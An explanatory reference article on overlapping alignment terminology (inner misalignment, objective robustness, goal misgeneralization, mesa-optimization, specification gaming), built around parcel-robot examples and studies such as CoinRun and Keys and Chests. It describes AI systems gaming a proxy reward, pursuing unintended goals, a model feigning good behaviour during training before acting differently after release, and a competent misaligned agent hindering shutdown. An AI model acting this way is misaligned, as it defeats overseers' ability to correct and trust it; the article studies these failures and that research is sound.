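# Overlapping names for the same AI alignment failures, from inner misalignment to goal misgeneralization

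## What do these labels name, and when is a label redundant?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and why they sometimes do not. Researchers have often given several names to what may be a single kind of failure. Inner misalignment, objective robustness failure and goal misgeneralization form one family of labels, and wireheading, reward hacking, specification gaming and reward tampering form another. A newcomer cannot tell from the names alone whether they describe seven problems, two, or some number in between. This matters because an engineer who misidentifies a failure may repair a part of the system that was working.

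### How training produces behaviour

In reinforcement learning, engineers train an AI system instead of writing out what it should do in each situation. They start with a program that has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and let it act, often in a simulation. A rule called the reward function scores its behaviour, and a training algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The reward is only a score used to change the parameters, and the system cannot enjoy it or save it up. Training produces a policy, the learned rule by which the system chooses its actions.

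Things can go wrong at two points in this procedure. Designers usually care about something that no computer can measure directly, such as customer satisfaction, so they score a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as a star rating. They can also train the system on only some of the situations it will later encounter. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called a distribution shift. A policy that did well in training may do badly in use, and designers can't detect this from the training scores, which come entirely from the training situations.

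### One robot, two failures

Suppose a company wants a robot that carries each parcel from the unloading dock to the gate printed on its label. In one version, staff scan every parcel when it reaches its gate, and the engineers make the reward function give one point per scan because scans are easy to count. A delivery takes a minute, so a robot that delivers parcels earns 60 points an hour. But a scan takes two seconds, and the reward function doesn't rule out scanning the same parcel twice, so a robot that holds one parcel in front of the scanner all day earns 1,800 points an hour. Training drives the parameters towards that behaviour, and the robot ends up standing at the scanner. It fails at the intended task because the reward was wrong, even though the learning worked.

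In a second version of the story, the engineers give one point for each parcel that arrives at the gate on its label, and repeated scans earn nothing. This reward function matches exactly what the company wants. During training, though, only the east gate is open, and every parcel is labeled "east". The company then installs the robot in a new warehouse with four gates. The robot drives smoothly, steers around the forklifts, and takes every parcel to the east gate, including the ones labeled "north".

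*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives a general account of how this second kind of failure becomes possible. It can arise when two settings of a policy's parameters both score well on the training data but produce different behaviour on later data. For the robot, one setting might produce the rule "read the label and go to that gate" and the other "go east". Both rules earn the same point on every training parcel. If the labels in the new warehouse are spread evenly over the four gates, the first rule delivers all the parcels correctly and the second only a quarter of them. Because the two rules score the same in training, which one the robot learns depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on inductive biases, the tendency of a given model and training method to favour some solutions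 over others.

Whether the robot's failure counts as goal misgeneralization depends on its competence. If the robot had driven into a shelf because the new floor was shiny, it would still have behaved badly after a distribution shift, but it would make no sense to say it was pursuing a different goal. Shah and colleagues classify such breakdowns separately, as capability failures. They reserve "goal misgeneralization" for a system that could do the intended task in the new setting but competently does another task instead.

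You can tell the two stories apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function. Standing at the scanner scores very well, but taking a north-bound parcel to the east gate scores zero, and would have scored zero in training if such a parcel had come up.

### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

In 2018, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind published a scheme that generalises this contrast. As Shah and colleagues restate it, the scheme separates three objectives. The ideal objective, or "wishes", is the hypothetical one that the designers have in mind and that would describe good behaviour. The design objective, or "blueprint", is the one they use to build the system; in reinforcement learning, this is the reward function. The revealed objective, or "behaviour", is the one that best describes what the system does.

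| | Ideal objective | Design objective | Revealed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning robot | Each parcel reaches the gate on its label | As many scans as possible | As many scans as possible |
| East-gate robot | Each parcel reaches the gate on its label | Each parcel reaches the gate on its label | Every parcel reaches the east gate |

The scanning robot's failure is a mismatch between the ideal and design specifications, which Shah and colleagues call outer misalignment or specification gaming. The east-gate robot's failure is a mismatch between the design and revealed specifications, which they call inner misalignment or goal misgeneralization. They use the two labels in each pair almost as synonyms. Other writers define some of the four terms more narrowly, and this difference causes much of the later confusion.

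The revealed objective is an outside observer's description of the robot's behaviour. It does not imply that the robot represents the east gate as a goal, let alone wants to get there. It can also vary with the setting. In the training warehouse, the robot's behaviour fitted "follow the label" and "go east" equally well, so an observer could have named either one. The robot's behaviour distinguishes between them only in the new warehouse.

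Real systems can be harder to classify than the robots in a story, because the diagnosis depends on the training feedback, which outsiders seldom know. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave several sentences of practical advice. Perhaps the training questions were mostly innocuous, so that "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" earned the same scores. In that case InstructGPT resembles the east-gate robot. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, and they might have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal. If so, the feedback itself was at fault, and the model is closer to the scanning robot. One of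 InstructGPT's developers guessed, in private correspondence with the DeepMind team, that the raters had probably disagreed on such questions, and the team left the case open. The failure can't be reliably labelled from the transcript alone, because the transcript looks the same under both explanations.

### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists encountered the problem of overlapping names more than a century ago, and their two terms for it apply well to AI alignment. The older term is the "jingle" fallacy, which means taking two things to be the same because they share a name. In *An introduction to the theory of mental and social measurements*, Thorndike (1904) quoted a Professor Aikins for the term when discussing the phrase "college student". The phrase covers men and women, part-time and full-time students, and first-years and graduates, but people come to treat it as one concept because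 it always sounds the same.

Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, recounts that history and adds the opposite mistake, the "jangle" fallacy, which is taking two things to be different because they have different names. His example was "intelligence" and "achievement" in schoolchildren. He estimated, from the tests then in use, that what the two words referred to overlapped by at least 90 per cent. Educators nevertheless divided a pupil's achievement age by the pupil's mental age and treated the result, the accomplishment quotient, as a fact about the child. Kelley thought the quotient was usually untrustworthy because it depended on the remaining 10 per cent, which the tests were too unreliable to measure. Even for pupils whose two scores were far apart on the best tests available, he advised reading a quotient of 140 as a true value between 110 and 120. The exact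 percentage is specific to the tests of the 1920s, but in general, having two words for something can lead people to assume there are two quantities and to calculate with them as if they were separate.

He wrote that near-synonyms can mark a fine distinction, as when someone calls a man "upright but not honorable", and he did not conclude that one of the words should be dropped. He objected to people sorting a whole population by a distinction that only a few cases can support.

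Both fallacies are still common in psychology. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, illustrate jangle with "grit" and "conscientiousness", two supposedly separate traits that researchers have measured with the same statement, "I finish whatever I begin". Their example of jingle is "orderliness", a label that covers both "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything", although a spontaneous person can be tidy. They also cite a count of more than 38,000 named constructs, most of them rarely used, in the American Psychological Association's database of tests.

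Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, argues that psychologists have been too quick to merge overlapping constructs. Standard statistical tools detect jangle fairly easily, because two scales that measure the same thing correlate strongly, but they mostly miss jingle. Researchers who look for redundancy therefore find it, and risk discarding real distinctions along with the duplicates. Wulff and Mata favor merging more than Hartman does, but they accept a version of this point, noting that a person's feeling of stress and their blood level of the stress hormone cortisol are closely related in meaning, yet a theory may need both.

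Alignment terminology is open to both mistakes. Some of the seven labels in the two families may be jangle, different names for the same failure. "Reward hacking" also has at least two established senses, so two people can agree about it while talking about different things.

### A test for redundancy

Psychologists can check such suspicions with a guideline that Lawson and Robins published in 2021 for judging how serious a jingle or jangle fallacy is. *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) proposes refinements to its statistics. Part of the procedure compares how two measures correlate with other variables. If "grit" and "conscientiousness" are one trait, they should predict school marks, income and other outcomes to about the same degree. Alignment researchers cannot use this comparison directly because no questionnaire measures inner misalignment.

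The rest of this reference therefore uses its own test for redundancy. Two labels are redundant if and only if they cover the same cases, have equivalent definitions and call for the same remedy.

Even when two labels meet the middle condition, equivalent definitions, their cases and remedies are worth comparing separately. Equivalent definitions would guarantee the same cases and remedies if people used labels strictly as defined, but definitions in this field are loose, and writers stretch labels to cases the definitions never covered. Remedies deserve their own check because the purpose of a diagnosis is to choose one. A difference in wording that never changes what an engineer would do is small, even if it is philosophically interesting.

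Two labels can cover the same known cases and still have different definitions. In its narrow sense, inner misalignment applies only to a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that itself searches for actions that score well on an objective it represents internally. Suppose every robot so far caught going east had turned out to be a mesa-optimizer. Inner misalignment in this sense and goal misgeneralization would then cover the same known cases. Their definitions would still differ, because Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour and don't assume an internal search. A robot that went east out of simple learned habit would be a case of goal misgeneralization but not of inner misalignment in the narrow sense.

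A shared remedy is weak evidence by itself that two failures have the same fault. Training in a wider range of warehouses could well fix both the east-gate robot and the robot that hits a shelf when the floor is shiny, even if their faults differ, just as rest can help with two different illnesses.

The third part of the test separates the scanning robot from the east-gate robot most clearly. Both fit the broad description "a system that pursues a goal its designers did not intend", and many people would call both simply "misaligned", but their remedies have little in common. The scanning robot needs a new reward function, because training it in more warehouses would only teach it to stand at the scanners there too. The east-gate robot already has the right reward function. It needs north-bound parcels in its training, or a way to detect when "follow the label" and "go east" conflict, so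 that it can stop and ask a person. Shah and colleagues include both wider training data and deferring to humans when the candidate rules conflict among their proposals for goal misgeneralization. They treat a sound scoring function as a prerequisite.

One of their experiments illustrates the first option. In a simple grid world, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into them. The team trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. By the later steps the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting the now useless shields and got fewer apples as a result. A second agent, trained on episodes of 100 steps that included monster-free stretches, behaved almost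 exactly like one trained on the full 200. The reward function was the same throughout. The team knew which situation was missing from the training because they had designed the grid world to produce the failure. They concede that it is much harder to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter for a system that will work in the open world.

We can detect jingle by asking the same three questions about two uses of one word. If "misaligned" describes the scanning robot in one paper and the east-gate robot in another, the two uses differ in their cases and their remedies, and a fix from the first paper will not work for the second. The verdict may also be a matter of degree. Kelley's pair overlapped by 90 percent, and some alignment labels may overlap to a similar extent, so that the difference is real but few actual cases fall under only one label.

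## How did one failure come to be called inner misalignment, objective robustness failure and goal misgeneralization?

The people who named the east-gate robot's kind of failure knew each other's work. Vladimir Mikulik co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced "inner alignment", and soon afterwards a note that prepared the way for "objective robustness". Rohin Shah gave feedback on that 2019 paper and on the 2021 paper about objective robustness, then co-wrote the paper on goal misgeneralization. Unlike Kelley's educators, who used two words without noticing how far they overlapped, the alignment writers noticed the overlap and mostly changed the name on purpose, to drop an assumption that came with the previous one.

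### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

The earliest name comes from an analogy with evolution. In March 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the dangers of advanced AI, described the worry in *Optimization daemons*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Natural selection favours organisms that copy their genes, and in one case it produced brains that could make their own plans. At first those brains pursued goals that closely matched having descendants. Then people began to create and share ideas, their circumstances changed quickly, and their goals no longer reliably led to reproduction. Yudkowsky called an optimizer that arises this way a "daemon" of the process that produced it, so humans are daemons of natural selection.

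He feared that an advanced AI might repeat the pattern by heavily optimizing some part of itself. In his example, that part takes over the whole system to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. The possible precautions he listed included keeping the optimization too weak to produce a daemon, as he thought it was in every system at the time, or confining it to designs too simple to contain one. The wiki entry *mesa optimization* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, gives "inner optimizer" as another early name and credits Wei Dai with a similar idea on an older mailing list.

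In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed replacing "daemon" with "mesa-optimizer". They thought "daemon" was misleading because it came from discussions about humans and evolution and made software sound like a person. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word that they translate as "below", the opposite of "meta".

Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, did the searching. Most trained networks are like the bottle cap, but a network could also learn to run a search itself,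 for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. That network would be a mesa-optimizer, and the training algorithm that found it would be the base optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues warned readers not to picture the mesa-optimizer as a little agent inside the network, because it is the network itself.

There are then up to three objectives to keep apart. The base objective is the one that the training algorithm uses to select a model, which in reinforcement learning comes from the reward function. The mesa-objective is the one that the learned search uses to select actions. Nobody writes it down. It is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training. The behavioural objective is the one that an observer would infer from what the system does, or, more formally, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. (Inverse reinforcement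 learning is a family of methods that work backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it.)

The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues called it "inner" because both objectives lie within the machine learning system. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. A mesa-optimizer is "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data, but not across all the situations it might meet. Hubinger and colleagues also described inner misalignment as one cause of the "reward-result gap", a term Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 for the difference between the reward a system trains on and the reward its behaviour suggests.

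Their illustration is a maze in which every door happens to be red during training. The reward function gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise

These two functions give identical scores in every training maze. If the engineers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might go to the doors, or it might navigate just as skilfully to the red objects.

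Like the east-gate robot, the maze agent is inner misaligned in this narrow sense only if it searches. An observer couldn't tell from its behaviour whether it does, because being an optimizer depends on internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues said in a footnote that they assumed search was enough to produce a coherent objective, but that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for one.

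They also described the danger more loosely, without mentioning search, as a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". So the paper that introduced "inner alignment" contained both a narrow definition and a broader idea, and readers differed in which one they adopted.

### Splitting robustness in two

Mikulik (2019) developed the broader idea in *2-D Robustness*, a short note that had found no natural place in the 2019 paper. Machine learning researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, how well a system keeps performing when its situation changes. Mikulik proposed two quantities, how well the system's capabilities carry over to new situations and how well its objective does. The capabilities of the robot that drives into a shelf on a shiny floor carry over badly. The east-gate robot keeps its capabilities, but its objective carries over badly.

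Using two axes shows that more robustness can make things worse, which a single axis hides. If an agent's objective is wrong, its operators would be better off if it became confused in new situations than if it stayed competent enough that it might hinder people who try to shut it down. Mikulik still wrote about mesa-optimizers, but the same two axes can apply to a system that runs no search.

He admitted that he had no obvious way to measure either axis. A reader who commented on *2-D Robustness* suggested a way to measure capabilities: use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new situation, train a fresh system on that reward function until it does equally well, and count the training steps this takes. A system whose behaviour takes many steps to match is highly competent at whatever it is doing. This method relies less on a person's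 judgement of what counts as competent, but it depends on inferring a sensible reward function. Another commenter pointed out that this inference goes wrong when a system is bad at planning, because anyone who assumes it is doing exactly what it wants will mistake its errors for preferences.

In November 2020 Hubinger tried to settle the vocabulary by keeping "inner alignment" for the gap between base objective and mesa-objective and calling the broader idea "objective robustness".

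| Term | What it describes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Impact alignment | An agent | It takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | An agent | The best possible policy for its behavioural objective would be impact aligned |
| Outer alignment | A training objective | Every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned |
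| Objective robustness | An agent | The best possible policy for its behavioural objective agrees with the training objective |
| Capability robustness | An agent | It performs well on its behavioural objective even in new situations |
| Inner alignment | A mesa-optimizer | The best possible policy for its mesa-objective agrees with the training objective |

The phrase "best possible policy" is there to set mistakes aside. A well-meaning agent can still blunder, and Hubinger wanted to describe what it would do if it never did. He then linked the terms in a chain of implications:

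inner alignment → objective robustness

outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

The reasoning behind the first line is that a mesa-optimizer's behaviour should follow its mesa-objective, so if that objective matches the training objective, the behaviour will too. In the second line, outer alignment ensures that the training objective captures what people care about, and objective robustness ensures that the model's behaviour aims at that objective. An intent-aligned model can still be incompetent, so the last line adds capability robustness.

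The arrows run in only one direction. A model that isn't a mesa-optimizer can be objectively robust without being inner aligned, because it has no mesa-objective to align. The east-gate robot has an outer aligned reward function, and the robot is capability robust but not objectively robust. Determining whether it is also inner misaligned requires finding out whether it plans its route by searching or just has a habit of turning east.

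### Testing for the failure under its second name

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) reported what they believed was the first experiment to deliberately produce the failure. They used Hubinger's newer term, "objective robustness failure", because many people associated "inner misalignment" with mesa-optimization. They worried that readers would mistake their results for the first demonstration of a mesa-optimizer, when they hadn't looked for an internal search. They treated misaligned learned optimizers as a special case of the problem they were studying.

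Two of the games in their paper nevertheless came from proposals that used the older terms. Hubinger had suggested the idea behind one of the mazes in a 2019 post about investigating inner alignment, and Matthew Barnett had proposed Keys and Chests the same month as a simple way to show "mesa misalignment". The experiments hardly needed to change to fit the new label, because recording only an agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it runs a search.

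Koch and colleagues defined an objective robustness failure for an agent trained to maximize a reward function R. The failure occurs when the agent's environment changes and it earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different function R′. They based "appears to optimize" on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it will do, so the agent need not represent R′ anywhere.

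They also listed the conditions for the failure. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn general skills, since otherwise it will memorize a sequence of moves and fail when things change. A proxy must also roughly track the true reward in training and later stop tracking it. Since most real tasks need varied training and are full of proxies, they thought the outcome would depend mainly on inductive biases. An agent is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler or easier to predict than the true reward, or that gives reward more often.

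All the experiments used adapted versions of Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates new levels, so an agent can't win by memorizing them. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. The team normally trained each agent on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. After training, the team moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes hitting the coin by accident.

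The team then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of levels. They counted deaths and getting stuck as failures of capability, and reaching the end without the coin as failures of objective. Failures of objective became less common as the share of randomized levels rose, and randomizing just 2 per cent, about 2,000 levels out of 100,000, made a clear difference. As with the apples and shields, though, the researchers already knew which situations were missing from training.

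The same thing happened in a maze where the agent was trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when the team moved it, the agent still went to the corner. The team suspected that the agents in both games learned rules about position because such rules are simpler to follow, as "keep going right" is simpler than "find the coin".

To remove that option, they trained another maze agent to reach a yellow gem that appeared in random places, then had it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it always chose the star, so it had generalized by colour rather than shape. This result doesn't fit the definition as neatly as CoinRun does, because the training reward doesn't determine which choice is right. Choosing the star is a mistake if the designers wanted the agent to collect gems,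 but not if they wanted it to collect yellow things.

Keys and Chests tests a proxy that is only a useful step toward the reward, whereas the proxy in CoinRun matched the reward perfectly during training. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a sensible way to earn reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still pursued keys as a goal. It went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it could use only half and gained nothing from the delay. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

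The coin and the end of the level were indistinguishable in training, so the reward didn't favour one over the other, and a sceptic might say that the agents did nothing wrong. Koch and colleagues accepted that description and thought it was exactly the difficulty. They compared it to a well-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer can't recover a person's true reward function from behaviour because many functions explain the same behaviour. Similarly, many possible rewards fit the agent's experience in training. Their games showed that the failure can happen, and their argument about proxies led them to expect it in complex real tasks, but they made no claim about how common it would be in practice.

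### The change to "goal misgeneralization"

In 2022 Koch and colleagues published a revised version of the paper, with Langosco as first author, and retitled it *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a footnote, they replaced "objective robustness" with the term that Shah and colleagues had chosen. The paper by Shah and colleagues had not yet come out, and the reference list gives it as "forthcoming". Shah and colleagues cited CoinRun, the mazes and Keys and Chests as existing examples of goal misgeneralization. The same behaviour by the same agents therefore appears in the literature under both names, so for these cases at least, the two names are straightforward jangle.

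The revision also made the definition more exact. The intentional stance leaves a lot to judgement, since with enough ingenuity you can find a goal for anything. Hubinger and colleagues had already remarked that even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The team therefore used a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg had published in 2018 for testing whether a goal explains a system's movements better than a set of fixed responses does.

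The method compares two families of explanation. An "agent" knows where it is and heads for a goal. A "device" has no goal and simply looks up an action for each thing it observes, such as "if there is a wall ahead, go left". The analyst takes a record of the system's movements, written τ, and works out how probable that record would be under each possible goal R. Since nobody knows how error-prone the system is, the calculation allows a chance ε of a random move at each step and averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Adding up the results, with a weight η for each goal, gives the agent mixture:

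p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

The device mixture has the same form, with a sum over all the possible lookup tables d in place of the goals:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | d) dε

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new setting and the agent mixture assigns its behaviour a higher probability than the device mixture does. Suppose the agent mixture assigns a certain path a probability of one in a million and the device mixture assigns it one in a billion. If the analyst considered agents and devices equally likely beforehand, the path is a thousand times more likely to have come from a goal-directed agent than from a device. If the device mixture had assigned the higher probability, the low reward would count as a capability failure.

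The team illustrated the measure with paths on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They imitated their maze agent with paths that took the shortest route to the old goal after the real goal had moved. They imitated a capability failure with paths that wandered at random for up to 50 steps, or until they crossed a familiar route, which they then followed. For the comparison, they gave every reachable square equal weight as a possible goal and let the devices observe only the kind of square directly ahead. These choices are reasonable, but the result depends on them. A device that could observe more of the grid could explain more of the same behaviour without any goal. It would also be hard to write equivalent lists of goals and reflexes for a chatbot.

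### A definition for any learning system

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover a chatbot too. Theirs doesn't require reinforcement learning, and like the 2021 definition it doesn't require an internal search. They built it from two more basic ideas. A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well, without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the new setting,

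- the model's capabilities include those it would need for the intended goal,
- its behaviour isn't consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They called their account of capability provisional, since it isn't obvious how much tuning still counts as "quick".

Shah and colleagues added the condition on capabilities to the definition that Langosco and his co-authors used. Suppose the new warehouse prints its labels in ink that the east-gate robot's camera can't detect, and the robot drives smoothly to the east gate with every parcel. This could be goal misgeneralization by the 2022 Langosco definition, because the robot earns little reward and its route is best explained by a goal. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because no quick tuning could teach the robot to read labels it can't see. The disagreement matters for the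 repair, because more training parcels won't help a robot that needs a better camera.

In their Monster Gridworld, an agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. The example shows that goal misgeneralization can be a matter of degree. They described a range of goals that would have fitted the training, from preferring shields only while monsters are present to always preferring them, and the agent's behaviour in long episodes fell somewhere in between. During training, the agent had sometimes gained a point for eating an apple and had never gained anything for picking up a shield. This evidence against the unwanted goal was in principle enough to work out what the reward was for. But an agent with a strong preference for shields did well anyway while monsters were around, so training did little to change that preference.

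Another example uses a language model and no reinforcement learning. The team gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked dialogues about expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each dialogue the computer asks the user for the values of the unknown letters and then gives the answer. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three. Given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" and correctly answered 8 only after the user replied "6", even though the prompt had told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. The behaviour fits the goal "ask at least one question, then compute the expression", which would have worked in all ten dialogues. Gopher could do the arithmetic, so this isn't a failure of capability. The "training" here consists of ten examples in a prompt, with no change to the model's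 parameters, which is a much looser use of the word than the 2021 definition would have allowed.

Most of these cases came from settings that the researchers had designed to produce the failure. One exception is an agent that other DeepMind researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When Shah and colleagues paired it with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that one too. It collected one penalty after another, even though its input included its past rewards and it could in principle have noticed. When they turned its view of the world upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. They counted only the first result as goal misgeneralization. Following the wrong partner also led to more penalties than getting stuck, because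 an agent that does nothing avoids most of them.

The new definition left some confusion over names. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization in which the model searches with an explicit objective. For Hubinger and colleagues, though, mesa-optimization isn't in itself a failure. A mesa-optimizer can be robustly aligned, meaning that its objective matches the training objective everywhere, so only a pseudo-aligned one would count as goal misgeneralization.

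### The names in 2025 and 2026

Readers in 2026 still meet all these names because the older texts are still read. "Mesa-optimizer" has kept its 2019 meaning of a model that runs a search. "Objective robustness" appears mostly in work from 2020 and 2021, since the team that had used it in a title dropped it a year later. "Goal misgeneralization" refers to a model's behaviour, whatever happens inside it.

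"Inner misalignment" needs care because some writers, including Shah and colleagues, use it as a synonym for goal misgeneralization, while others follow Hubinger's 2020 definitions and apply it only to mesa-optimizers. If the writer hasn't defined the term, a reader can check whether the argument requires the model to be searching for ways to achieve an objective.

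## Do the three names cover the same cases, and are they more than distribution shift?

A third use of "inner misalignment", besides the narrow and broad ones, depends on how thorough the training was and excludes the east-gate robot. All three give the same result in the easy cases, so a reader may be well into an argument before noticing which one the writer means.

### Three readings of inner alignment

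Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, applies the term "inner alignment" only to mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if a system that pursued its mesa-objective perfectly would do no harm by the standard of the training objective, so the two objectives don't have to be identical.

On Shah's reading, the reward function only has to encourage good behaviour in the training situations, and anything that might go wrong afterwards falls under inner alignment or robustness. The argument for this division is that a reward function affects a model only through the scores it actually gives, so the rewards it would have given in situations that never came up have no influence on what the model learns.

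John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, used "inner alignment" much more narrowly in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), keeping it for faults in the training algorithm's search. If a trained policy behaves badly in use but no other policy would have scored better in training, then a top score doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and the fault lies in what the designers chose to train on. If some other policy would have scored better, a perfect training algorithm would have found it, so the fault lies in the algorithm's imperfect search. Wentworth's model case of a search fault comes from genetics. Parents normally pass on their genes at random, but some gene variants are passed on more often than chance predicts, and they can persist even if the animals that carry them have somewhat fewer offspring.

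For Wentworth, "what the designers chose to train on" includes the training situations as well as the reward function. By his definition, the east-gate robot is outer misaligned even though its reward function is right, because its engineers trained it in a warehouse with one open gate.

Arike compared the three readings in 2022, using a maze to show where they differ. A system has to find the exit. Every training maze has a green cell immediately to the left of the exit, and some have other green cells as well. The system learns to find a green cell, step to the right, and look for another green cell if it is still inside the maze. In the first three rows below, the system is a mesa-optimizer.

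| What happens | Hubinger | Shah | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every later maze also has a green cell beside the exit | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Some later mazes have no green cell beside the exit, and the system searches forever | Inner misaligned | Inner misaligned | Not an inner failure |
| Training included mazes without that green cell, but the engineers stopped before the system had mastered them | Inner misaligned | Unclear | Inner misaligned |
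| A system that runs no search fills small mazes with copies of itself until one copy is at the exit, and in a large maze it can't make enough copies | Not an inner failure | Inner misaligned | Not an inner failure |

Shah's verdict on the third row is unclear because nothing changed between training and use, so the system didn't fail to generalize. The last row is debatable too. Arike counted it as inner misalignment on Shah's reading because the system seems to pursue copying for its own sake. But Shah and colleagues published a condition on capability later that year, and a system that can't make enough copies to reach the exit may not meet it. Its failure would then be one of capability.

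### The dispute over birth control

Wentworth and his critics argued mostly about human evolution, with natural selection as the training process and people as the optimizers it produced. Wentworth claimed that birth control is an outer alignment failure and masturbation an inner one. Our distant ancestors had no access to birth control, so a desire for it didn't reduce the number of children they had. Even perfect selection for reproduction in their environment would not have removed that desire. Masturbation was always available to them and presumably wasted a little effort, so perfect selection would probably have eliminated it.

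Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that no training environment matches the world exactly. He thought Wentworth's definition would make practically every problem that appears after deployment an outer alignment problem, and that the most worrying scenarios are those in which an AI system gains abilities it never had in training. Wentworth answered that designers can make a system robust to the shifts they care about without training it on every situation, and that doing so is part of the outer alignment problem.

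Hubinger's objection was about what "outer alignment" means. He judges an objective function over all the data a model could ever meet, and Wentworth had judged it over the training data. If the objective is "reproduce" in every environment, modern people who use birth control have departed from it, and the failure is an inner one. Wentworth then added a note to his post. He now thought that his critics counted errors of generalization as inner alignment failures more or less by definition. He found this a reasonable way to divide the subject, though with misleading names, and restated his own point in a form that avoids them:

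outer alignment + no generalization error + full optimization → alignment

Written this way, the dispute over birth control is about whether the middle term belongs with "outer" or "inner", and the answer doesn't change what an engineer would do. Both sides would add four-gate warehouses to the east-gate robot's training. The maze system whose engineers stopped training too early needs a different fix. Its training already included mazes without the green cell, so it doesn't need a wider variety of mazes. It needs longer training or a better training algorithm. Wentworth's boundary therefore separates failures that need different fixes, a difference that broader uses of "inner misalignment" hide.

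The choice of reading also matters for deception. A model might be able to tell when it is in training, behave perfectly until its developers release it, and then do something else. Its training score may be the highest possible, so Wentworth would look for the fault in the training objective and environment. Hubinger classes deception as an inner alignment failure, provided that it requires a mesa-optimizer, so his reading focuses on the objective inside the model. Adding more training situations might not help, since the model would behave well in those too.

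### Can every failure count as a failure of objective?

Any definition based on behaviour needs a way to determine a system's objective, which is harder than the robot examples make it seem. The robot that drives into a shelf because the floor is shiny shows why. If an analyst infers its objective from everything it does, assuming it never makes a mistake, that objective has to include driving into shelves on shiny floors. Judged by that objective, the robot is flawless. This method turns every failure of capability into a failure of objective, and the "objective" it produces only describes what the robot did.

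The analyst could allow for mistakes, but would then have to decide which actions were mistakes and which reflected odd preferences. Inferring the objective from the training record alone doesn't help either, because "follow the label" and "go east" fit that record equally well.

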